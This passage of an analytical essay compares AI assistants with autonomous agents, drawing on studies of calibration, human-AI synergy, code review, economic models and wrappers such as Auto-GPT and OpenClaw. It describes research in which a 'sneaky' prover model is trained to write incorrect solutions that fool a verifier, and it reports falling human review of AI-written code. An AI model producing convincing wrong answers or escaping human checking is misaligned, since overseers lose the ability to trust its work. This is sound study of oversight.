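| Persistence over long tasks | Large | Small |
| Operating a computer | Large | Small for most people |
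| Checking its own work | Large | Moderate |

### Calibrated confidence

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely are correct. Calibration lets a person decide case by case whether to rely on the model. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that a person and an AI together generally can't outperform the better of the two alone if the rule for combining their answers uses only their overall accuracy.

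For example, suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 trials correctly and the researcher gets 70 right. If she knows only those totals, her best policy is to accept the model's answer every time, which gives 80. Now suppose the model marks 30 trials as uncertain. It gets 65 of the other 70 right but only 15 of these 30. If she decides the 30 herself and gets 21 right, the total rises to 86. The total rises only if she does better than the model on those 30 trials. If they are hard for everyone and she also gets only half of them right, it stays at 80.

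An agent can use the same marks to decide whether to reread an uncertain trial, look for a second report or leave the trial out, and calibration also helps it recognise when to stop. The person still benefits more because she may know something the model doesn't, whereas an agent that asks the same model again will often get the same mistake.

People do not always use this advantage well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either alone. It reports that Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) meta-analysis of 106 experiments found augmentation on average but no synergy, with pairs doing significantly worse than the better member alone. Working together helped more when the person was better than the AI to begin with. When the AI was better, the person's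 involvement often made the result worse.

The experiments predate current models, but the problem may also lie with the people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have paid too little attention to what people can learn about working with AI.

### Explanations a person can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an OpenAI experiment on whether training a model for correct answers makes its work harder to check. The researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Its solutions got longer, often solved the same problem several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds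 to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions the model wrote before this training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the model, which they called the prover, against a verifier with about a thousandth of its pretraining compute. The training repeated two steps:

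1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover played one of two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned rewards for incorrect ones that did.

The verifier's next round of training included the sneaky solutions, so old tricks stopped working. Over several rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the ones from before training, but the model had gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the "legibility tax".

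OpenAI's researchers suspected that they had overstated the legibility tax, because the model's working and its explanation were the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to rewrite the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this on similar problems. Their solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the answers were still right after the second model had rewritten them. A single model trained in roughly OpenAI's way got 22.3%. That drop is much larger than the one OpenAI found, so part of it may come from the set-up, which used small models and didn't let the single model reason before it wrote its solution. Kim and Lee noticed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

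If the result holds for larger models, making answers readable may reduce accuracy only slightly, and an agent builder who doesn't need readable answers can leave out the second model. Some builders will need them, though, because an agent that directs other agents has to give clear instructions and check the results, often with a smaller, cheaper model. Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover to produce answers that a small model could check, and people found those answers easier to check too.

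When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Agents that check others of equal ability may therefore have little use for explanations that people can follow, though the experimenters couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause. Readable explanations give human assistance only a partial advantage, which is probably larger where agents don't rely on much weaker checkers.

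### A model of what the user knows

An assistant that keeps track of what its user understands can skip the parts she knows and correct what she has misunderstood. It also helps when the user can work out what the AI knows, and people differ in how well they do this. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without AI. They used item response theory, a method common in exam scoring that estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability from the pattern of answers. They estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with AI separately, and found that the two were distinct.

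In one study, people who were better at inferring and adapting to another's point of view did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. Moment-to-moment changes in how much a person did this also affected the quality of the AI's responses. But this is an ability of the user, so the study doesn't show that a model can be trained to have a matching one.

GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, raised them by 23, about four-fifths as much. Riedl and Weidmann call both gains synergy, but the gains are measured against people working alone, so they count only as augmentation in the stricter sense. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, criticise such comparisons because they don't show whether the AI adds to the person's work or replaces it.

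The ability to model others is useful even in a system with no human user. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which ten agents each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. When the experimenter told them to think about what the others might do, they took on complementary roles that served the goal, and the group's behaviour became much more stable. The game is artificial, but agents that divide up real work also have to anticipate each other.

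Agents also deal with people who aren't in charge of them, such as customers or fraud victims. An agent that writes phishing emails would benefit from knowing what its target believes. In a product that helps a person decide, the ability to tell what someone believes is much more useful to the person than to an agent, but training it could also make some harmful agents more effective.

### Asking good questions

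Riedl and Rosas offer a way to describe what a question can add. They use mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If P is what the person knows, M is what the model knows and Y is the right answer, then

I(P, M; Y) = shared + unique to P + unique to M + synergistic

The last term is information that the person and the model have only in combination. Suppose the researcher knows which of two protocols a clinic followed, and the model can tell from other documents which one was valid. If the clinic was equally likely to have followed either protocol, and either was equally likely to be the valid one, neither fact alone helps decide whether to include the trial, but together they determine the answer. A model that asks which protocol the clinic followed can use this information, while an agent with nobody to ask has to find out some other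 way or guess.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) measures how much such exchanges help, using a test environment in which a person and an agent work on the same document or data and can message each other at any time. It compares agents working alone with agents that can talk to a user, with both running on the same models. The tasks were planning a trip, writing a paper's related-work section, and analysing tables of data.

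In the main test, 99 people took part in 150 sessions with an agent based on GPT-4o. Users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the literature reviews. For the reviews, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 79%, so the advantage there could be small. The autonomous agent received only the initial request, while the collaborative agent could learn the user's preferences as it worked. The test is therefore good evidence for the value of communication, but it favours tasks in which the user's wishes matter a lot. The researcher's preferences should matter less in a review of the evidence on vitamin D.

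The results were more mixed when a language model played the user, using information that the agent didn't have. The finished work was usually better, but the agents more often ran out of steps before finishing. The following table covers travel planning and counts an undelivered plan as zero. The agents that worked with a user had an extra planning module.

| Model | Delivered alone | Average quality alone (0 to 1) | Delivered with user | Average quality with user (0 to 1) |
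|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 0.57 | 94.1% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 0.60 | 85.3% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 0.52 | 73.5% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 0.48 | 70.6% | 0.50 |

Only Claude gained clearly on this measure. Real users stepped in to make sure every task was finished, so a simulated user may be a poor substitute for a person on this important point. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may leave fewer tasks unfinished.

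The agents often collaborated poorly. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real users, such as an agent that didn't tell the user what it was doing. In 40% of the sessions, the agent lost track of the situation. One kept running into the same coding error instead of asking for help.

Developers can fix some of these failures without changing the model. The planning module, which makes the agent first decide whether to act, send a message or wait, raised Claude's delivery rate for travel plans from 67.7% to 94.1%. In a separate test with 20 professionals per task, the same agent did better when people could interrupt it at any time than when they had to take turns with it, and 70% preferred being able to interrupt.

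A later paper, *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, used the same environment for 1,482 sessions with simulated collaborators. Adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating their work. Both papers used simulated users to test existing models, so they don't show whether training a model with such users would make it a better partner for real people.

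A model's ability to ask good questions helps people almost exclusively, but part of that skill is noticing which missing fact would change the answer. An agent also needs to do this to decide what to search for next.

### Teaching and resisting flattery

Of these abilities, teaching comes closest to helping only people. A good tutor sometimes holds back the answer so that the student can work it out, but doing this with an agent would only waste its time. A model might teach a smaller model during training, but it wouldn't need to consider whether the smaller model was bored or discouraged. Teaching could also help people and AI work better together, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did better when the person was stronger to begin with.

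Resisting the tendency to flatter probably helps a person more than an agent, because flattery can reinforce a person's own mistake and she may enjoy hearing it. It also matters for agents, since a model that tends to agree with its user may also agree with another agent. If one agent reviews another's report and accepts every claim, the review is useless. An agent can also accept a false assumption in its instructions and spend hours building on it. None of the experiments above measured how much more flattery harms people than agents, if it does.

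### Abilities that agents need more

Persistence over long tasks mainly helps agents, because a person using an assistant keeps the project going herself. She would lose little if the model couldn't work alone for eight hours, but she would lose something if it became confused in a long conversation or by a long document.

Operating a computer is similar. This ability helps agents much more than people, because the researcher can already open a spreadsheet and click its buttons, while an agent that can't do this can't use any program without an API. However, someone who can't use a mouse or keyboard might gain a great deal from an assistant that can, and others would be glad to hand over data entry.

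A model's ability to check its own work helps both a researcher and an autonomous agent, but it helps the agent more because the researcher already does some of that checking herself. A researcher who is tired or knows little about the subject may benefit nearly as much as the agent.

### Testing people and models together

Developers can test persistence and computer use automatically, but testing how well a model teaches or asks questions requires a person to take part. In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that such tests would direct development towards helping people instead of replacing them, and would let researchers measure helpfulness directly. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026).

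The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Haupt is a fellow, describes a version with two budgets, K for computing and L for minutes of human time. If the score is f(K, L), an agent working alone scores f(K, 0). A researcher could then test for asymmetry by improving one ability in a model, holding K fixed, and checking whether the score rises only when L is above zero.

Such tests are expensive and hard to reproduce, and many machine-learning teams have little experience of running experiments with people. Haupt also notes that no simulator of human users is widely trusted, and the gap between real and simulated users in Collaborative Gym supports this. A developer could still use simulators to find promising changes and then test only those on people.

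Better measurement wouldn't by itself change what developers want. A company that sells agents could run the tests, find that its model works poorly with people and decide that its customers don't care. The proposal would most affect companies that already sell assistants and lack a good way to compare how well models assist people.

### How large the set is

Few abilities help people but are of no use to agents. Only teaching passes the strict test, though user modelling and asking good questions come close. The other three abilities that favour people also matter to agents, especially those that work in groups.

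The set of abilities that help a person more than an agent is larger if it includes parts of abilities that only a person needs, such as an explanation at the right level or a question at a convenient moment. Developers can add some of these parts without retraining the main model. Kim and Lee used a separate model to rewrite solutions, and Shao and colleagues improved their agents' teamwork with a planning module. A product builder could make similar changes, which would improve assistants and leave agents largely unchanged.

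How much better explanations and questions are worth depends on whether the person still adds something. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams assessing whether research in quantitative social science could be reproduced, and the AI-led teams did worse than the AI-assisted ones. In that setting, a capable person could make use of better explanations and questions. Where the model is better than the person at every part of a task and knows everything she knows, they can help her understand the result but can't do much to improve it.

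## Whether agents gain more than assisted people from a better model

Many jobs contain a part that only a person can do, and a better model doesn't shorten that part. This bottleneck argument is the main reason to expect agents to gain more from each new model than people with assistants do. It applies Amdahl's law, with the person as the slow step.

Suppose a job takes a researcher 60 minutes by hand. A model can do 40 minutes of it, such as finding trials and extracting their results, and she spends the other 20 judging which trials to trust. If the model does its part ten times as fast as she would, the job takes 4 + 20 = 24 minutes, which makes her 2.5 times as productive. A model a hundred times as fast would cut the job to 20.4 minutes, a further gain of only 18%, and no model could cut it below the 20 minutes she spends on judgement.

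In the formula for an assistant's output, h·c^α, the exponent α measures how strongly output responds to a better model. If c is the model's speed, α in this example equals the share of working time that still depends on the model. That share falls from 0.67 to 0.17 as the model becomes ten times as fast.

### An agent whose work somebody checks

Now suppose an agent does the whole job while the researcher works on something else, and she spends 10 minutes checking the result. If the agent has failed, she throws the result away and does the job by hand. With a success rate of q, her expected time in minutes is

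10 + 60(1 − q)

This is less than 24 minutes when q is above about 77%. If checking takes 20 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 93% of the time to be faster than the assistant.

| Agent's success rate | Her time with a 10-minute check | Her time with a 20-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 80% | 22 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 90% | 16 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 95% | 13 minutes | 23 minutes |
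| 99% | 10.6 minutes | 20.6 minutes |

On METR's software tasks, several leading models of early 2026 finished jobs of about an hour roughly 80% of the time. That success rate would be just enough if checking the work took 10 minutes, but far from enough if it took 20.

The formula slightly understates the agent's value, because after a failure the researcher could use her assistant and spend 24 minutes instead of 60. The agent is then worth trying at any success rate above 42% if checking its work takes 10 minutes, or above 83% if checking takes 20. Better assistants therefore help agents indirectly, by reducing the time needed to recover from their failures.

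The time an agent can save her is also limited. As its success rate approaches 100%, her time per job approaches 10 minutes, so she can finish six jobs an hour with a perfect agent and three with a perfect assistant. Further improvements to the model don't widen that gap. If she checks every job, β, the exponent for agents, falls towards zero just as α does, and whether the agent or the assistant saves her more time then depends on how long a check takes compared with the judgement it replaces. If both take 20 minutes, a perfect agent saves her no more time than a perfect assistant.

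Agents keep gaining from better models only if people stop checking their work. A person who doesn't check spends time only on repairing failures. If each failure takes L minutes to repair and the success rate is q, her expected time per job is (1 − q)L, which halves whenever the failure rate halves and approaches zero as the model improves. At a 95% success rate, checking every job takes her 13 minutes per job on average, so she saves time by not checking as long as a missed failure takes less than 260 minutes to repair, a little over four hours. At 99%, that limit rises to 1,060 minutes, or nearly 18 hours. A better model therefore gives people a reason to leave more kinds of work unchecked.

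### What happened to checking in software

Programming is a good place to test this, because agents are most advanced there and each stage of the work leaves a record. A programmer submits changes as a pull request, which colleagues usually review before anyone merges it into the main program.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. Of the 802 developers in the data, 564 were active for at least three months. In that group, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that rise had causes other than AI. The paper's main estimate is that AI increased output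 1.46-fold at the level of use reached by April 2026. This estimate compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month.

Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. AI-written changes that humans reviewed took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than comparable changes by the same author.

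The company acted roughly as the arithmetic predicts for an employer that expects missed errors to do little harm. So far that expectation looks reasonable, because developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before. But reversals only reflect errors that somebody notices soon, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

The study is less informative about α. Monthly spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose about twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. That fits a low α, but α concerns how good the models were, and spending measures how much people used them. He and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking for jumps in output after major model releases. The method found as large a jump after a made-up release in August 2025, a month without a launch, as after the real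 ones, so it couldn't isolate the effect of better models.

They treat the company as a near-best case, and its shift away from human review may not be typical either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, the share of pull requests reviewed by people was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use than for the rest, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

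### From more code to more software

A pull request is not yet a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, as they adopted three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and unattended agents carry out an assigned task and submit a pull request.

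Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180%. But releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps during the apps' first three months didn't increase.

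Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose one stage's output rises by a factor of A, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then rises by a factor of

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code makes up for scarce human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is set to one half for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises it by 26%. Unlimited code would also give 26%, for the same reason that no model gets the 60-minute job below 20 minutes.

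The formula doesn't account for developers moving time from writing to reviewing, which would let more of the gain through. The estimates also come from comparing developers who chose to adopt the tools with similar developers a year earlier, although Demirer and colleagues checked this method on other programming tools.

The results give little support to the idea that autonomy has so far produced much more finished software. The separate effects on releases were about 10% for autocomplete and 20% for supervised agents. If those effects can be added together, they account for the whole 30%, which would mean unattended agents added very little. Rounding could hide a few points, and unattended agents were new during the study. Still, the extra commits from these agents had to pass through the same human stages as everyone else's.

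The chain also suggests that tools help most at late stages, where less of their effect is lost on the way to the finished product. A modest improvement in reviewing could therefore raise final output more than a large improvement in writing code. That improvement could come from an assistant that helps a person understand a change quickly, or from an AI reviewer that approves the change without her. According to a summary on MIT Sloan's website, the researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks. If it does so by replacing the reviewer, agents gain much more than assisted people.

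### Economic models of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, simulates an economy from 2025 to 2045 with and without autonomous AI. In Tool World, AI never replaces a worker. It makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, and the resulting inventions gradually raise everyone's output. In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce, each doing the work of between one and ten people, and their number can eventually grow faster as computing gets cheaper.

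Across 1,000 simulations, Agent World's economy grew by 5.8% a year on average and Tool World's by 2.0%, compared with 1.8% without AI. A few runs with explosive growth raised the average gap, and the median gap was 2.6 percentage points. By 2045 Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large on average. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of the runs, in which agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

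Most of this gap follows from the assumptions, as Sytsma acknowledges. The number of people limits growth in Tool World by definition, whereas agents in Agent World are perfect substitutes for people, so no job includes 20 minutes of work that only a person can do. Tools in Tool World also directly help only researchers, which leaves out the accountant who finishes a set of books sooner. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support, which Sytsma classes as highly speculative and varies a thousandfold.

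The simulations therefore assume that β exceeds α and show how large the effects could be. They also suggest that economies grow only slightly faster when agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. Sytsma calculates that safety and other benefits outside the model would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP to make up for choosing Tool World until 2045. The figure depends on how much a society dislikes risk, and it assumes that the safety problems in Agent World have already been solved.

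*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models who would gain from autonomous and non-autonomous AI. People run into problems of varying difficulty, and someone who is stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, whose time is scarce. Autonomous AI can do jobs itself or give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice. In the model, total output is higher with autonomous AI, because computing power not needed for advice would otherwise stand idle. This resembles Gwern's proof that an agent can do anything a tool can. An autonomous AI can still give advice, so restricting it to advice can't raise output.

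People with the least knowledge gain more from AI that only advises. Suppose someone can't solve any of the problems she meets, the AI can solve 85% of them, and advising on a job takes half as long as doing it. If the AI can only advise, there is more computing power than anyone needs, so its price falls to zero and she keeps the full value of her output, 0.85. If the AI can also work alone, it could produce 0.425 in the time it spends advising her. By Ide and Talamàs's formulas, she then pays 0.425 for the advice and keeps only the other 0.425. An improvement in the model also adds twice as much to her income if the AI can only advise. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI, which can handle routine work under their supervision.

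The higher output is good evidence for β over α only where an agent needs no more checking than a person would. Ide and Talamàs assume that an AI can do exactly what a person with the same knowledge can do. This assumption excludes agents that know enough to do a job but fail unpredictably, the problem that Rabanser and colleagues found in their tests of agents.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, treat human judgement as something that multiplies the value of a tool instead of taking a fixed slice of time. They describe work as a series of improvements. At each step the worker spots something to improve with probability γ, and each improvement is worth M after subtracting the cost of her effort. The work ends the first time she spots nothing, so its total expected value is

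γM / (1 − γ)

A worker with γ at 0.5 produces M on average, and one with γ at 0.9 produces 9M. If a better tool, such as a design program that tests ideas faster, doubles M, the first worker's output rises by M and the second's by 9M. Neither worker reaches a floor, so α doesn't fall as the tool improves.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that full automation may become less likely as tools get better. To automate a process, someone has to specify the judgements in advance, and better tools raise the value of a person who can make them on the spot.

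This assumes that the tool makes each improvement cheaper or more valuable but doesn't spot improvements itself, which may not be true of newer models. If a better model also raises an agent's γ from 0.8 to 0.9, the value of the agent's work rises from 4M to 9M, even if M stays the same. An agent would then gain much more from the new model than someone who could already spot improvements nine times out of ten. So whether β exceeds α may depend on whether new models improve mainly at carrying out work or at noticing what needs doing.

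### When the person makes the result worse

Involving a person takes time, and Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that it often makes the result worse too. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks, while people did relatively well with AI when they were creating something, such as a piece of writing.

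When a person and a model work together, a better model can improve the pair's decisions by less than it improves its own. Suppose a model decides whether to include each of 100 trials and gets 90 right. The researcher reverses ten of its decisions but can't tell which ones are wrong. On average she reverses nine correct decisions and one wrong one, which leaves 82 right. If the next model gets 98 right and she does the same, the pair gets about 88. The model has gained eight points and the pair only about six. A researcher who intervenes only where she has relevant information the model lacks would improve the score.

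Later evidence is mixed. In the 2026 comparison of teams checking social-science research, AI-assisted teams beat AI-led ones but did no better than people working without AI. That task left a good deal to human judgement, and the experts probably still knew things that the models didn't.

Gwern recounts that in chess, the person's contribution during a game shrank to almost nothing. A better program still strengthens a team of person and program, but only because the person lets the program play, so the assistant has in effect become a slower agent. Chess players could see this happening because every game has a clear result.

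### Work without a cheap check

Nobody has such a scoreboard for much of the work people most want help with. A researcher can quickly check whether a summary matches a paper, but she may have to repeat an agent's search to learn whether it missed an important trial. A manager choosing between two drug trial designs may wait years for the result and will never see what the other design would have produced.

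The check then takes nearly as long as the job, or can't happen at all. If it takes 50 minutes in the 60-minute example, the researcher spends more time with even a perfect agent than the 24 minutes she spends with an assistant. The success rate q is also unknown, because measuring it requires someone who can tell successes from failures. An employer can't know whether an agent has passed 77% or 93%, and can't reliably estimate L, the loss from a missed failure.

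This doesn't make the assistant good at such work. The person can't easily tell whether its advice was sound either, and developers have trouble training models on tasks that nobody can score, so c may rise more slowly there for both products. But the person has her own knowledge of the case, which she can use without first judging a finished answer. How much a better model adds to that knowledge has been measured less than anything else in this comparison, because most studies count outputs that are easy to count.

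Employers may also hand work to an agent without checking the results, because the agent costs little and its mistakes stay hidden. The gain from autonomy would then look largest where nobody records the losses. At the company He and colleagues studied, the target was the number of merged pull requests, which didn't measure how much less of the code people examined.

Making such work easier to check, as Elicit tries to do, helps the researcher but also makes agents more attractive. If checking the 60-minute job takes 10 minutes instead of 20, the success rate an agent needs to beat the assistant falls from 93% to 77%.

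## Whether limits built into a product hold when others can use the same model

A builder who wants people to keep checking claims can build a product that requires it. The literature-review assistant in the vitamin D example could add a claim to the review only after the researcher accepts it, with no setting to turn this off. The usual objection, the wrapper argument, is that other people can call the same model, so anyone can run it in a loop to get an agent that does the same review without asking the researcher to approve each claim. The limit then applies only to people who choose the limited product, many of whom would have checked the claims anyway.

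In *On AutoGPT*, a 2023 blog post, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed one hope for making AI safe, which was to build models that only answer questions and pursue no goals of their own. He thought this could work only if nobody wrapped code around those models to turn them into agents, and people were already racing to do so.

### Loops around GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that answered in text. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, a games developer in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT, which Christiano and Habryka were soon arguing about. At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, posted a similar program, nicknamed BabyAGI. Nakajima told Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, that he was mainly an investor and new to GitHub.

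BabyAGI had 105 lines of code. It repeatedly had the model work on the first task in a list, add new tasks and reorder the list. Seth Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) estimates that it took about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing the code. The original version only wrote text about each task, but within weeks other developers had versions that acted on the internet.

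These programs were easy to write but not very useful. Mowshowitz found some reports that Auto-GPT helped with market research, but mostly it lost focus, got stuck in loops or left work half done. A commenter on Herd's article who had spent several days with both programs was surprised that they drifted off course even when writing blog posts from a list. The commenter realised that a person's constant corrections in ordinary chat had helped more than they seemed to.

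Mialon and colleagues (2023) introduced the GAIA benchmark and used it to compare GPT-4 by itself, inside Auto-GPT, and with plug-ins (add-on tools such as a web browser) that a person picked for each question. The questions had three levels of difficulty.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per answer, Levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 and 0.2 |
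| Auto-GPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4 with plug-ins a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 and 10.5 |

A person who did little more than choose the model's plug-ins got at least twice Auto-GPT's score in under a minute. Nobody could reproduce the plug-in scores exactly, because the available plug-ins kept changing. Mialon and colleagues also suspected that the way Auto-GPT called the model had lowered its score.

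Herd's commenters disagreed about what the failure meant. One thought the fault lay in the model, because even a crude loop would have brought out any ability GPT-4 had to act alone. Another had spent a long time getting ChatGPT to run Dungeons & Dragons games and found that the arrangement of prompts and memory made a great difference.

Later results give each of them some support. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% on GAIA's 165 public questions in one general-purpose harness and 49.7% in another, while the best system, running Claude Opus 4, scored 64.8%. On ARC-AGI-3, however, harnesses that kept the model's reasoning between moves beat those that discarded it by tens of points. But a loop around GPT-4 could do very little in 2023, and competent loops do well now largely because developers have since trained models to act, so the wrapper argument is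 much stronger than when people first made it.

### OpenClaw and the price of a loop

The best-known wrapper of 2026 is OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own computer and connects to Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's models. The user sends it instructions through a messaging app such as Signal, and it can work with their email, calendar and files. By early March 2026, about 247,000 GitHub accounts had starred it, which is similar to bookmarking.

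Many users ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, which costs a fixed amount each month. Anthropic ended this on 4 April 2026. Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, cited capacity, writing that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude, but they had to pay for what it used. The Next Web (2026) put the increase at up to 50 times some users' previous monthly cost.

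Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, instead accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then shutting out the open-source one, according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026). Cherny replied that the problem was an engineering one, and pointed out that he had just contributed code to make OpenClaw cheaper to run. Both men had a commercial interest in their version. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) finds the capacity explanation plausible, since a flat price is based on average use and an agent can send requests around the clock.

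Anthropic has adjusted the terms several times since. Zed, a code editor company, told its users that from 15 June subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on their plan, for agents outside Anthropic's own tools. In July, Junaid's *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) still quoted a notice that Anthropic would charge for outside harnesses by the amount of text processed. Since 7 October, according to Soha's Vietnamese news article *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* (2026), the $100 and $200 personal plans have included credits of $100 and $200 respectively for users to run their own applications and agents. The free plan and the cheaper Pro plan include none.

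Anthropic has been stricter about who may resell access. Its *Legal and compliance* page requires developers of outside products to pay through the API and forbids them to send requests through their users' subscriptions. The Russian news article *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (iXBT, 2026) reports that a ban on reselling subscriptions was due to take effect on 12 November.

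These rules set who pays for agents and how much, but none forbids them. The provider itself sells an agent, Claude Code, and would have written the rules differently if it wanted to favour assistants. Price is still an obstacle. An analyst in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* calculated that a daily OpenClaw assistant would now cost $25 to $50 a day, which the analyst found unacceptable. That is $750 to $1,500 a month, so a $100 credit would last two to four days, though it might cover the whole month for someone with lighter needs.

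### Whether agents exist and how people work

The wrapper argument mixes a claim about what is possible with a claim about what most people do. OpenClaw settles the first. A limit in one product doesn't stop agents from running on the same model. Only the model's provider can cut off their access, and it can no longer do so once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

A limit built into a product can still affect how people work, even when they can switch to an agent that runs on the same model. Suppose 1,000 researchers use a literature-review assistant and 50 of them leave for an agent. The other 950 still read the claims and decide which ones to accept.

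The number of people who leave can also be misleading, because an agent may do far more work than a person with an assistant. Let w be the share of users who leave and k the amount of AI work each of them runs, as a multiple of what someone who stays runs. Then

Agents' share of the work = wk / (wk + 1 − w)

If 5% of people leave the assistant for agents and each runs as much work as before, agents do 5% of the work. If each runs 20 times as much, agents do 51%, although 95% of people still work with an assistant. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's complaint about capacity suggests that the multiple can be large.

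The number of doctors who leave is the relevant figure if the worry is that doctors will stop checking evidence. The total amount of agent work matters more for the danger that agents break into computer systems. Who runs the agents also matters there, because a single criminal with a good harness could do a lot of damage.

### Why many people stay with a limit

People often stay with a default because they never think about it. If the assistant waits for the researcher's approval by default and she never opens the settings, the limit holds, even though she could remove it in ten seconds. How well this works depends on how many users change the setting, which the company can count from its own records. That share may change over time, since people who have used coding agents for longer tend to let more actions through without looking.

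But whoever sets the default can also set it to favour agents. Soha reports that in September Anthropic began putting the abilities of Cowork, its agent for office tasks, into every conversation for Pro and Max subscribers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) describes a version for large organisations in which each conversation starts as a chat, moves into an agent session when a task needs one, and returns the finished work for review. Anthropic announced this version on 23 October, left it off for existing customers at first, and planned to turn it on by default on 16 November.

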